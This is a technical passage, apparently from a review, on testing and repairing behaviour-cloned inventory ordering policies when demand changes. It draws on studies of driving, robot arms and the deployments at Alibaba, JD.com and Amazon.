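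The same teachers were more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Policies that began as copies of a simple rule or an optimiser, and were then trained with cautious reinforcement learning, cost roughly 3 to 4 percent more than the optimiser on 100 new cases. On a measure that included penalties, they exceeded it by about 7 to 11 percent.

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) tested cloned policies that reroute power through a grid. Some tests included unplanned outages, which the training data lacked. The paper suggests that the outages may have widened the gap between the clone and the expert. An outage changes the grid, though, so it is more like a factory closing than a surge in demand. The training data also paired similar inputs with different expert actions, and the paper proposes adding forecasts of production and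 consumption to tell them apart. A cloned ordering policy that sees only its inventory position has the same difficulty when demand moves between two levels.

*Imitation learning with artificial neural networks for demand response* (2024) describes a heat-pump controller that copies optimal decisions and needs no forecast when it runs. Its training data came from buildings similar to the one it controls, so the change in demand was from one building to another. This tests whether a policy works for users with different habits, but an unusually cold winter could put all of the buildings outside the range of the training data at once.

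*Runtime Task Scheduling using Imitation Learning for Heterogeneous Many-Core Systems* (2020) trained policies to assign tasks to different kinds of processor on one chip. The policies matched their expert with more than 99 percent accuracy and generalised to applications not seen in training. The generator policies had almost the same match rate but failed, so agreement with the expert isn't enough to predict how a clone will perform. New applications are also a different challenge from a surge in tasks, which would lengthen the queues.

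*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for ride-hailing, has a clearer design. It trained its algorithms on demand estimated from historical trips, then tested them on that demand, on a slightly noisy version, on the same demand rates in a shuffled order, and on a surge in one corner of the city between 8 and 9 p.m. A similar test of a cloned policy would also have to run the expert on all four demand patterns, because the expert may also perform worse when demand changes.

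## Testing a cloned policy before it is deployed

Held-out error costs almost nothing to calculate, so it is usually the first thing a builder learns about a clone. The firm, however, needs to know how much more the clone's orders would cost than the expert's. The handover argument behind DAgger's guarantee gives this difference exactly. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ again be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ on day $t$ and leaving the rest of the run to the expert. Then

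$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q^*_t(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))-Q^*_t(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))\big].$$

Each term is the cost of one day's deviation from the expert's order, averaged over the states the clone reaches. Held-out error uses the expert's states instead, and it measures how far the clone's order is from the expert's rather than how much the difference costs.

Cost matters because two clones can have the same held-out error but different costs. Suppose one clone of the example warehouse's rule orders up to 90 units instead of 100, and another orders up to 110. Each differs from the expert's recorded orders by ten units every day, so their held-out errors are equal. If demand is roughly normal with a daily standard deviation of 4.5, the expert's rule costs 13.7 a day on average, the clone that orders up to 110 costs 20.1, and the clone that orders up to 90 costs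 31.1.

The states chosen for a test can hide a complete failure. Suppose that unmet demand is lost and a clone has learned to order whatever sold yesterday. This matches the expert perfectly in an established shop. But if a new shop opens with empty shelves, nothing sells, so the clone orders nothing and the shelves stay empty. Testing on held-out records from the established shop would miss this failure because they contain no such day.

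### Evidence from driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured this problem for self-driving cars in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 steering networks and tested each on 25 trips through a simulated town. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error on recorded driving and the share of trips completed had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded drives included noise in the steering, and to 0.77 when the recordings included cameras facing 30 degrees to each side. Those cameras show roughly what a car sees after it has turned off its path, so the error is then measured in some of the states a faulty clone would reach. A builder of an ordering policy can similarly measure error at shifted stock levels.

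Changing the error measure also helped. Codevilla and colleagues counted how often the steering was wrong by more than a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. In 12 comparisons between models, the model that drove best had the lowest count ten times and the lowest squared error six times. Two of the models they examined had similar prediction errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

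Newer driving measures score the consequences of a planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. Distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving score across seven methods, which was not statistically significant. A score that checks whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. One method had the best safety marks but dropped from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving, where the simulator penalised it for going too slowly. An ordering policy that always overstocks would similarly do well on a test that measured only service.

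### Measurements on robot arms

The most detailed recent evidence comes from studies of robot arms, in which nothing like demand changed. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. He measured the action errors of 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared them with the results of 930 attempts by a real arm. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the table because he also trained it on recordings without the pause before the operator's first movement. A useful error measure would have a correlation near −1 with success, since policies with lower error should succeed more often.

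| Policy type | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause included | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

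The first two columns nearly match, so within a policy type the error gave almost no information beyond the number of demonstrations. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. Across the five rows, with 200 demonstrations each, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally did worse. Diffusion Policy trained with the pause had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

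In 96 percent of that policy's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. This failure cannot appear in held-out demonstrations, because the operator always moved. A policy that stays still can even score well on the pause, where staying still is the correct action. Removing the pause from the training recordings raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the error on the matching held-out recordings was slightly higher.

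The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations. With the same policies, the arm started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Testing on held-out data recorded in the original light could not have exposed that weakness, just as testing on records of steady demand cannot show how a clone would respond to a surge.

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a better offline measure among 67 candidates. They had tested 281 policies in about 1,700 attempts to grasp and insert a network cable with a robot hand. They counted a measure's correlation with success as reliable only if it remained significant after a correction for testing many measures and kept its sign whichever policy they left out. Five measures passed, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80, but only among 21 policies of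 one family. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement is, and they are so closely related that they are effectively one measure. In the same group, the best validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success.

Smoothness would be a risky measure for an ordering policy, because a clone that simply repeats its last order is perfectly smooth.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculated squared error only at decisive moments, such as grasping an object or aligning it with a target. An AI agent found these moments by watching the recordings. The measure also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would and allows for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, its correlation with success was −0.74, compared with −0.56 for ordinary squared error. The rank correlations were −0.87 and −0.61. Restricting ordinary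 squared error to the decisive moments, with no other changes, gave a rank correlation of −0.78.

The new measure has limits. When the test tasks required skills absent from training, the rank correlation was still −0.69, but the policy with the lowest error succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the best one. Results were also weaker and less consistent in two real-world tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. A firm that trains a policy on one planner's orders and validates it against another's could have the same problem.

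*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for ordinary action error, which correlated more strongly with real-world success than the other two measures tested. The correlation held across network designs and batch sizes. Training loss also correlated with success, but validation loss did not.

### How the findings fit together

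Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between loss and action error. Many of these policies are diffusion policies or work similarly. Their loss measures how well the network removes noise from a recorded action at every noise level, while action error measures the error in the final action. In Cowling's experiments, the held-out loss of such policies rose two- to fivefold during training while their action error fell by up to 29 percent.

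Stopping training when validation loss is lowest can therefore leave a policy of this kind performing badly. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations reached its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, but at that point it never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10 percent. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* reports the same pattern, and also that success can keep rising after action error has levelled off. If an ordering network outputs a single quantity and is trained on squared error, its loss is already an action error, so it avoids this problem but not the others.

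The results also depend on which policies the researchers compare. Allshire and colleagues compared policies with different designs, batch sizes and amounts of training, and averaged each one's success over 150 attempts. A badly trained policy makes mistakes in many ordinary situations, which held-out demonstrations contain. Cowling's repeated training runs on the same data produced much smaller differences in error. Most of those policies also had only ten attempts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in the success rate, so even a good measure would have had little to detect.

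Errors are also hard to compare across policy types. Cowling measured each type's error over the number of steps it executes before taking a new observation, which ranged from 24 to 100, and errors are larger for steps further ahead. This explains part of the +0.90 correlation. SmolVLA and π0.5, the only pair with equal step counts, had similar errors of 4.98 and 5.11 but succeeded in 38 and 73 percent of attempts. Among attempts in which the arm moved, they succeeded in 71 and 73 percent. Once the arm had started, SmolVLA's error had a correlation of −0.81 with success, so the error was informative about the part of the task that the demonstrations contained.

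This account does not explain one result from Huang and colleagues. When they varied only the amount of training data, policies with lower ordinary error tended to do worse, the opposite of what Cowling found within each policy type. However, they compared just five policies, and lower error at decisive moments did tend to go with better performance, as expected.

For an ordering policy, held-out action error is useful for finding broken training runs and deciding when to stop training, but it is not enough for choosing between finished policies. It is more informative if the builder reports it separately for decisive days, such as those before a promotion or with little stock, and keeps the sign of each error.

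### Accuracy and cost in stock control

Studies of demand forecasts provide a closer parallel to ordering, although they test forecasts rather than cloned policies. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) paired 38 forecasting methods with the same order-up-to rule and replayed 20,330 real orders for spare parts. The ranking by accuracy correlated at −0.555 with the ranking by complete orders filled, so the more accurate methods tended to provide worse service. Methods that predicted too much demand in quiet periods left more stock on the shelves. A service score leaves out the cost of holding that stock, so the result doesn't show that those methods were cheaper.

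Two studies measured cost as well as forecast accuracy. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) simulated spare parts and found only a weak link between the two. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covered ordinary food sales, the forecast with the lowest squared error had the second-lowest inventory cost. The mismatch between accuracy and cost therefore seems greatest when demand is rare and irregular, and results for one kind of product may not apply to another.

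### Nearly identical weights, very different results

Even two versions of the same network can perform very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned policies for simulated walking robots under easy conditions, with 1,000 demonstrations, a deterministic expert and a network able to represent the expert's policy. The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over a run of 1,000 steps varied widely, sometimes between one weight update and the next.

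They traced the swings to the random choice of examples for each update, which slightly changes the weights. A simplified model shows how this can matter. Let $\theta$ be the policy's one parameter and $\mu$ its ideal value. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^2$, but the reward is

$$J(\theta)=\begin{cases}-(\theta-\mu)^2 & \text{if } |\theta-\mu|\le\epsilon,\\ -C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

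where $C$ is much larger than $\epsilon^2$. Crossing the edge at $\epsilon$ hardly changes the loss, but it makes the robot fall over.

Stock corrections in a warehouse have a similar stability threshold. With a two-day lead time, a rule that corrects a fraction $k$ of the shortfall in stock on hand is stable only for $k$ below 0.618. Over 300 days, a swing in stock shrinks to about 8 percent of its size at $k=0.60$ but grows about 21-fold at $k=0.64$, unless orders reach zero first. When stock is five units short, the two rules' orders differ by only 0.2 units, so their held-out errors could be almost the same.

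Averaging the weights over many recent updates greatly reduced the swings in every setting Block and colleagues tried. Larger batches and a falling learning rate also helped but slowed training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last tenth of training raised one policy's success rate from 29 to 60 percent, though the study trained each configuration only once.

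The builder should test the exact weights that will be used to place orders and repeat the test after every retraining, even if the loss has not changed. Training several copies from different random starts shows whether a good result was luck.

### Setting up a closed-loop test

Inventory is easier to simulate than driving. When a driving test replays recorded traffic, the other cars cannot react to the policy. Replaying recorded demand tests an inventory policy in closed loop, unless stockouts drive customers away or the records include only sales and omit unmet demand.

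Some evidence also suggests that simulation predicts real performance. Allshire and colleagues compared 12 policies on three robot tasks and found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real success rates. Someone building an inventory policy can check the simulator by feeding it a past year's orders, deliveries and demand and comparing the stock it calculates with the recorded stock. This comparison would reveal a one-period difference between simulated and real delivery times, which could otherwise hide a shortage when the policy is tested.

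Barati and Hu warn that details such as the treatment of shortages, limits on orders and the definition of performance can change which method performs best. Every policy should therefore face the same rules and the same demand sequences. Using the same sequences also reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the difference between two policies' costs, by 90% if those costs have a correlation of 0.9 across sequences. The builder should also count every crash or impossible order as a failure, as Chin and colleagues did with missing forecasts, rather than quietly substituting an order from a simple rule.

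One quick check before the full test is to raise the recorded inventory position by ten units, which should lower an order-up-to policy's order by ten. If the order doesn't change, counting errors won't affect the clone, but it also can't correct its stock. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports a similar result in a robot task. The policy that seemed most robust to faulty readings on recorded data was the most fragile in closed loop, and across 16 policies, the more sensitive ones tended to succeed more often.

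### Demand scenarios

The table lists suggested scenarios for a policy trained on demand averaging 20 units a period. Each should run with and without random variation, and some runs should start with empty shelves or far too much stock.

| Demand | Example | What it would suggest if the clone did much worse than the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Average stays at 20 | Copying errors that the clone fails to correct |
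| Trend | Average rises from 20 to 30 over 60 periods | A target that stays fixed or lags behind |
| Season | Average moves between 15 and 25 every 30 periods | Orders that follow the cycle too late |
| Shock | Demand jumps to 40 for one period | Repeated large orders after the shock has passed |
| Regime change | Average moves to 30 and stays there | A target tied to the old level |
| Real demand | Months that the training data did not include | A pattern missing from the artificial scenarios |

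The length of a test run matters most when demand has a trend. If demand rises steadily from 20 to 30 over 60 periods, the clone with the fixed target of 72 and a two-period lead time has a backlog of under 3 units after 30 periods but nearly 18 after 60. A 30-period test would therefore end just as the failure began.

A cloned policy needs to be tested on both a shock and a regime change, because a policy that never reacts can look good in the shock test alone. Suppose demand is 40 for one period and then returns to 20. The clone with the fixed target and its expert, which expects demand to stay at its latest value, both have a backlog of 8 units for three periods. The expert also raises its target to 132 and orders 100 units. Its stock then rises to 72 and takes three periods to fall back to 12, so it pays 120 more in total than the clone. If the jump in demand had been permanent, the clone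 would have paid far more. The clone's lower cost in the shock scenario therefore comes from the expert's mistaken forecast that demand would stay at 40, and is not evidence that the clone is a good policy.

The builder should leave real demand at its original level and not rescale it to the training average.

### Comparing the clone with two planners

The clone's cost alone doesn't show what to fix. The builder also needs results for the expert, for a blind planner that sees only what the clone sees, and for an informed planner that also knows the current demand model. The gap between the clone and the informed planner then has two parts:

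$$\text{clone}-\text{informed}=(\text{clone}-\text{blind})+(\text{blind}-\text{informed}).$$

The first part is cost that a policy could have avoided by using the same observations better, and the second is the value of the missing information. For example, when demand steps from 20 to 30, the fixed-target clone costs 4,050 more over 30 periods than its expert, a blind planner, while advance notice of the step would save the expert only 150.

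| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The clone does worse than the expert even in steady demand | It copies poorly or does not recover from its own errors |
| The clone matches the expert in steady demand but not after a change | The demonstrations did not cover the new demand |
| The clone matches the expert throughout, but the blind planner beats both | The expert is a poor one to copy |
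| The blind planner matches the informed one, but the clone does much worse | The observations are sufficient and the clone does not use them well |
| Only the informed planner does well | The observations lack something that history does not reveal quickly enough |

These explanations assume that both planners are good. If the blind planner forecasted poorly, the missing information would seem more valuable than it is.

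### Costs by scenario and in the worst runs

Costs should be reported separately for each scenario, because an average over all scenarios depends on how many of each the builder happened to include. Each scenario should also have a separate figure for its worst runs, such as the mean cost of the worst 5 percent. For example, a clone that costs 20 a day in every run has the same average as one that costs 14 in 95 percent of runs and 134 in the rest, but the second would occasionally leave the firm with empty shelves for a month.

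Estimating the tail takes many runs. With 30 runs, the worst 5 percent is only one or two runs, while 400 runs give 20. Simulating 400 runs is easy for a clone but may take more than an hour for a slow optimiser. The builder can instead find the clone's worst runs and then test the planners on just those demand sequences. If the planners also do badly on a sequence, the sequence is hard, but if only the clone does badly, its orders in that run are worth examining. Averages over runs selected this way are unfair to the clone, so they should be used for diagnosis and not for the overall comparison.

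### Expert labels on the clone's states

Two kinds of test run, both under the new demand, separate the effects of demand shift from those of policy-induced shift. In the first, the expert places the orders and the clone only records what it would have ordered. In the second, the clone places the orders and the expert records what it would have ordered, which supplies the labels. Errors that appear only in the second run mean the clone cannot return to the expert's path, while errors in both mean its rule is wrong for the new demand.

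A firm can test the clone on live demand by letting it suggest orders while a planner continues to place them. This shadow test is safe and covers current conditions. But the planner keeps stock at sensible levels, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether the clone can recover from poor ones. A useful next step is to let the clone order a few low-risk products while a planner watches.

Where the expert's label differs from the clone's order, the simulator can also estimate the cost of the error. It runs the rest of the period twice from that state with the same demand, once starting with the clone's order and once with the expert's. The expert places all later orders in both runs. The difference in cost, averaged over many demand sequences, is one term of the equation at the start of the section. Ranking disagreements by this average places a missed order before a promotion above a hundred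 small rounding errors.

### Monitoring after deployment

Even a thorough test covers only the demand its builder imagined or recorded. Once the clone is in use, the firm can check each day whether its inputs still resemble the training data. Separate limits on the latest demand, the inventory position and the outstanding orders will catch the largest changes, but they can miss unfamiliar combinations. If the demonstrations cover steady demand at both 20 and 30, an inventory position of 72 and a demand of 20 may each be familiar but never have occurred together.

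Smaller changes take longer to distinguish from noise. A standard method adds up the amounts by which demand exceeds a reference level. Suppose demand averaged 20 in training with a standard deviation of 10, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 30. It can calculate

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+D_t-25)$$

and raise an alarm when $S_t$ passes 50. If demand is normal and independent from day to day, this takes about ten days on average after the rise, and gives a false alarm about once in 940 days. A firm with 1,000 products would still get about one false alarm a day, so it may need a higher threshold or a combined signal for related products. A second sum is needed to detect falls in demand.

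If customers leave when the shelves are empty, this monitor can be useless when it is fed sales data. After demand rises from 20 to 30 without random variation, the clone with a target of 72 sells 30, 22 and 20 units in turn. The sum goes from 5 to 2 to 0 and then repeats, never coming near 50. A count of stockouts would reveal the problem, because the shelves are empty at the end of every day from the second onward.

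The clone's orders also need to be compared with a reference, because they can look normal while its stock is far too low, as happened with the fixed-target clone. The firm can calculate what the expert, or a simple rule with an up-to-date forecast, would order in the same state, and investigate any gap that persists.

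## Making a cloned policy cope with changing demand

The least disruptive way to repair a clone is to change the demand in its training data. A builder can also change what the network outputs, add a second stage of training, or keep the clone learning after deployment. As a last resort, a planner can take over the orders that the clone handles badly.

### Training on many kinds of demand

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's settings from run to run during training, so that the policy has to work across a whole range of conditions. To clone an ordering policy this way, the builder repeats three steps:

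1. Draw a demand process, with its own average, variability, trend, season and jumps, from the range the firm considers possible.
2. Run the clone under that demand while the expert labels the states it reaches.
3. Store each label with the recent demand history, or with estimates calculated from that history.

Without the history, labels from different demand processes conflict, and the clone learns a compromise, such as the target of 87, which suited neither low nor high demand.

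The history can go straight into a network with memory, such as Haines and Baisa's LSTM, or a statistical estimator can summarise it first. *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimator in a method called "train, then estimate and decide". During training, the simulator draws a product's demand distribution, lead time and shortage penalty, and the network receives the true values as inputs. After deployment, the network receives the latest estimates instead. The same network therefore serves every product, and it needs no retraining when an estimate changes.

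To produce the labels, a simulator tries several promising orders in each state, runs the current policy through many possible futures after each one, and records the order with the lowest average cost. A new network learns to predict these orders, and its policy becomes the starting point for the next round. The learning step is the same as in behaviour cloning, so a firm could use its own optimiser's decisions as labels.

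Training took about 16 hours on five large server processors. Temizöz and colleagues tested the network on 803 problems with lost sales. In the 320 with independent, unchanging demand and fixed lead times, its costs were 7.4 percent lower than those of the best base-stock policy when the shortage penalty was lowest, and 1.7 percent lower when it was highest. Compared with a base-stock policy that caps order size, its costs were 0.9 and 0.5 percent lower. All three policies met nearly the same share of demand, so the network did not save money simply by holding more or less stock.

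In those tests the network was given the true demand distribution. To estimate demand from sales instead, Temizöz and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival statistics. If a shop sells out after 20 sales, the estimator treats that day's demand as at least 20. At the lowest sale value tested, estimating demand reduced profit by 7.3 percent over 200 periods and by 1.1 percent over 2,000, compared with the same network given the true distribution.

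Each of these runs kept one demand distribution or one repeating cycle, so they didn't test how the method copes with a jump. An estimator that counts every past day equally would respond very slowly. After 200 days averaging 20 units and ten days averaging 30, the average is only 20.5. In the earlier example, where the target is three periods of forecast demand plus 12, the target would be 73 instead of 102. The estimator must discount old data or detect the change, even if the network can handle the new level.

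The training range also matters. Temizöz and colleagues trained on average demands from 2 to 12 units. In one setting the network still beat the capped base-stock policy at an average of 20, but across the wider set of problems it had fallen behind by 15. A version trained on averages up to 25 and higher shortage penalties took about 24 hours to train and did slightly worse on the original problems. Broader training therefore reduces performance in ordinary conditions, at least with a fixed network and computing budget.

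### Cloning a target that moves with the forecast

The fixed-target clone failed because it learned a constant target of 72 units. If the builder first divides the expert's target by its forecast, the clone instead learns a constant 3.6 periods of demand from the same records. When the forecast rises to 30, this gives a target of 108 units, compared with the expert's 102. The clone then holds 18 units instead of 12 and costs 6 more per period than the expert, whereas the fixed target costs 150 more. This change needs no labels from high demand. Zhao and colleagues' optimiser labels, which measure orders in days of demand, have the same advantage.

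A clone that outputs only the safety stock would do even better here. The warehouse adds three periods of forecast demand to the clone's 12 units, which reproduces the expert's rule exactly. Either way, the speed of the response now depends on the forecast. Exponential smoothing updates the forecast $f_t$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of its latest error:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\alpha(D_t-f_t).$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the target rises from 72 to 81 after one period of higher demand and to about 97 after five. The backlog clears by period 6. The table compares smoothing weights over 30 periods, using the earlier costs of 1 per leftover unit and 9 per unit short. The last column is for steady random demand with a standard deviation of 10.

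| Smoothing weight | Cost of a lasting step to 30, above weight 1 | Cost of a one-period jump to 40, above a fixed target | Standard deviation of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed target) | 4,050 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 323 | 57 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 60 | 12.6 |
| 1 (latest demand) | 0 | 120 | 30 |

Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 barely reduces the cost of a temporary jump, because the target rises less but stays high for longer. But the lower weight keeps the target steadier when demand is noisy.

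The largest deployment of this kind of structure is at Alibaba. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a network whose output passes through an order-up-to formula:

$$Q_t=\max\{\mu(I_t,x_t)^{\top}g(x_t)-\text{position}_t,\;0\}.$$

Here $I_t$ is the stock on hand and on order, and $x_t$ contains features such as lead time, season and upcoming promotions. The list $g(x_t)$ has five entries: short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. The network $\mu$ outputs a coefficient for each. The expert's rule in the example puts a coefficient of 3 on the forecast and adds 12. Alibaba trained the network with reinforcement learning, but a clone could use the same formula.

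In an offline test, Xie and colleagues trained policies on 50,000 products' records from July to September 2024 and tested them on records from February to April 2025. They measured the share of days that ended in a stockout and the average time a unit stayed in stock. With DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, removing the structure raised the stockout rate by 10.1 percentage points and the average time in stock by 6.1 days. Alibaba counted one percentage point of stockouts as about two days of stock, so the combined effect was equivalent to about 26 more days of stock.

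The structure helped much less with another training method, which directly calculates how each network weight affects simulated cost. On the same scale, the best structured version gained about 1.4 days over the plain version, and two other structured versions did worse than the plain one. Each policy had only ten tuning trials, and a DDPG trial took about 24 hours. Much of DDPG's gain may therefore come from easier training, which matters less if a cloned policy already trains well.

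Alibaba introduced DDPG with this structure in stages:

- In July 2024, it tried the method on 10 percent of its international products. Compared with the rest, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their time in stock by 9.53 days. Managers had chosen products with serious inventory problems, so some might have improved anyway.
- In April 2025, it extended the method to all international and 87 percent of domestic products. Compared with a simulation of the old system under the same conditions, stock stayed one day less for international products and two days less for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts.
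- By October 2025, the network managed all of the more than one million product and warehouse combinations.

Columbia Business School puts the reduction in stock at about $50 million and the annual saving in capital costs at over $1.8 million. Alibaba also aims to retrain the network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so these results reflect both the structure and regular retraining. The longest published comparison covers July and August, when Alibaba's Tmall platform has no major promotions, so it is good evidence of how the network performs in routine operation but not during a sudden jump in demand.

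### Limits on how the order can respond

A builder can also penalise orders that conflict with basic inventory logic. Researchers at Amazon test this in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025). If $y^0$ is the stock on hand and $y^k$ the stock arriving in $k$ periods, the best order with lost sales and a lead time of $L$ satisfies

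$$-1\le\frac{\partial Q}{\partial y^{L-1}}\le\dots\le\frac{\partial Q}{\partial y^0}\le0.$$

One more unit in stock or on order should never raise the next order, and should lower it by at most one unit. Recent orders should have the largest effect. During training, the method subtracts the square of any violation from the reward. A cloning loss could include the same penalty without extra expert labels.

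Maggiar and colleagues trained policies on an Ecuadorian grocery chain's sales from early 2013, a period that didn't include Christmas, and tested them on sales from 2014 onwards. The test period contained Christmas peaks and a surge after the April 2016 earthquake. After the surge, one policy without the penalty kept increasing its orders even though its stock was far too high. Its training had not covered such high stock levels, so its decisions there were almost arbitrary.

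The penalty prevented this kind of failure but hardly changed typical performance. With records from only 100 products, the median reward across 200 trained policies was 0.69 percent higher with the penalty. With 10,000 products, the medians were practically equal.

The penalty would catch only some of the faulty clones described earlier. The clone that ordered half its position minus 6 violates the rule because its order rises with stock. The fixed-target clone satisfies the rule because each extra unit of stock lowers its order by exactly one. The clone that ignores stock and orders the latest demand also satisfies it. To prevent the fixed-target failure, the builder would need another condition, such as requiring the target to rise by at least three units for every unit of forecast demand.

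A residual policy limits the network more tightly. A simple rule proposes an order and the network adds a correction. If the rule's target is 102 and the builder limits the correction to five units either way, the warehouse in the example ends each period with between 7 and 17 units. The corrections don't accumulate, because the rule recalculates the shortfall every period. Still, the residual policy in Barati and Hu's benchmark scored clearly lower when demand changed.

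These designs all rely on knowing roughly what a good rule looks like. Maggiar and colleagues warn that a network built around one exact rule is fragile, because a small change in how the system works can make that rule wrong. But a simple rule with a good forecast can perform nearly as well as a learned policy. On the Ecuadorian data, with no lead time, an order-up-to rule using a neural-network forecast earned more than 99 percent of what a fully learned policy earned, even over the period that included the earthquake.

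### Tuning the clone with rewards

After cloning, reinforcement learning can adjust a policy according to what its orders cost. Zhao and colleagues' ORPR model for JD.com does this after pretraining on an optimiser's labels. For each situation, the network samples several orders and scores them on two measures:

- The first is closeness to the optimiser's order, with a larger penalty when the two differ in sign.
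- The second comes from simulation. An order scores 1 if it improves both stock turnover and lost sales relative to the optimiser's order, −1 if it worsens both, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm then takes each order's total score and subtracts the average score of the other orders. If three orders score 2, 1 and 0, the adjusted scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A further term penalises moving too far from the pretrained policy.

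The evidence for this stage is mixed. In the promotion test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that the pretrained model saved 10.0 percent before reward tuning and 9.9 percent after it. The further gain came only from planners' decisions.

In September 2025, JD.com used the full model for 331 snack products. Their stock turned over 5.27 days faster than that of similar products under the existing system, and their in-stock rate was 2.29 percentage points higher. A comparison that also used the same month of the previous year gave smaller gains of 4.07 days and 0.47 points. The trial had no group using the clone before reward tuning, so it cannot show how much the tuning contributed.

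The rewards used for tuning also have to come from demand similar to what the clone will face. Suppose demand is exactly 20 in every training period. The expert's 12 units of safety stock are never needed, so tuning for cost would lower the target from 72 to 60. If demand then stepped up to 30, the tuned clone's backlog would be 30 units, compared with 18 without tuning, and its cost per period would be 270, compared with 162. Also, if the clone almost never samples targets near 102, it gets almost no evidence that 102 is better.

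A differentiable simulator avoids this sampling problem. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) and researchers at Amazon have promoted this approach for inventory. The simulator replays recorded demand and uses calculus to find how a small change in each network weight would affect the total cost. When demand is 30 and the target is 72, raising the target by one unit saves 9 per period, so training raises it. Once the target is above 90, each extra unit adds 1 in holding costs, so training lowers the target. If demand were random, training would add a safety stock to the target.

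This method needs records of true demand but no expert labels, and orders must not affect that demand. It can also overfit when there are few records. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues with ten demand sequences, an order-up-to network trained this way cost 9.7 percent more than an approximate optimum, compared with 8.3 percent for DDPG. With 20 sequences, the network did better than DDPG, at 6.6 percent compared with 7.5 percent. Cloning remains useful as a starting point, or when planners know things that the cost formula leaves out.

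Learning to search does more of the computation at decision time. The builder uses demonstrations to train one model to predict how the system will respond and another to score the results. The controller uses both to plan a way back to outcomes like the expert's. In a warehouse, the stock equation is already known, so the first model mainly has to predict demand. Planning can correct a stock level that the expert never reached, but if the demand model was trained only on demand averaging 20, the controller would still plan for 20 after the average steps up to 30. The scoring model has a similar weakness if it learns to give higher scores to the old pattern of orders.

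### Learning after demand has changed

After demand changes, the builder can run more DAgger rounds under the new demand and test the retrained clone before redeploying it. If the clone's inputs include an up-to-date forecast, the old labels are still correct for their own inputs and can stay in the data. If its only input is the inventory position, the old and new labels conflict, and the old ones need less weight.

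Discounting multiplies a record's weight by a factor $\gamma$ for each day of its age. Suppose the expert's target moves from 72 to 102 after a long steady period, and a clone with no demand input retrains every day on the expert's targets. After $n$ days of new labels, the clone's target is $102-30\gamma^n$. The backlog disappears once this target reaches 90, which takes nine days with $\gamma=0.9$ and 92 days with $\gamma=0.99$.

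Forgetting old data faster also discards information about seasonal demand. Even with $\gamma=0.99$, a label from a year ago has only 2.6 percent of the weight of today's, so last December's labels would have almost no influence on the clone. A fixed window has the same problem. Alibaba's 90-day window can't contain the previous year's examples of a seasonal peak, although the network's features may still indicate that one is coming.

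Change detection keeps all the data while demand is steady and discards the old data after an alarm. The running sum described for monitoring took about ten days to detect a rise from 20 to 30. If labelling, retraining and testing took another four days, the fixed-target clone would keep its backlog for 14 days longer than the expert, at an extra cost of about 2,100. A new estimate based on only a few days of data is also unreliable. If the rise was temporary, the clone will have adapted to a level of demand that has already ended.

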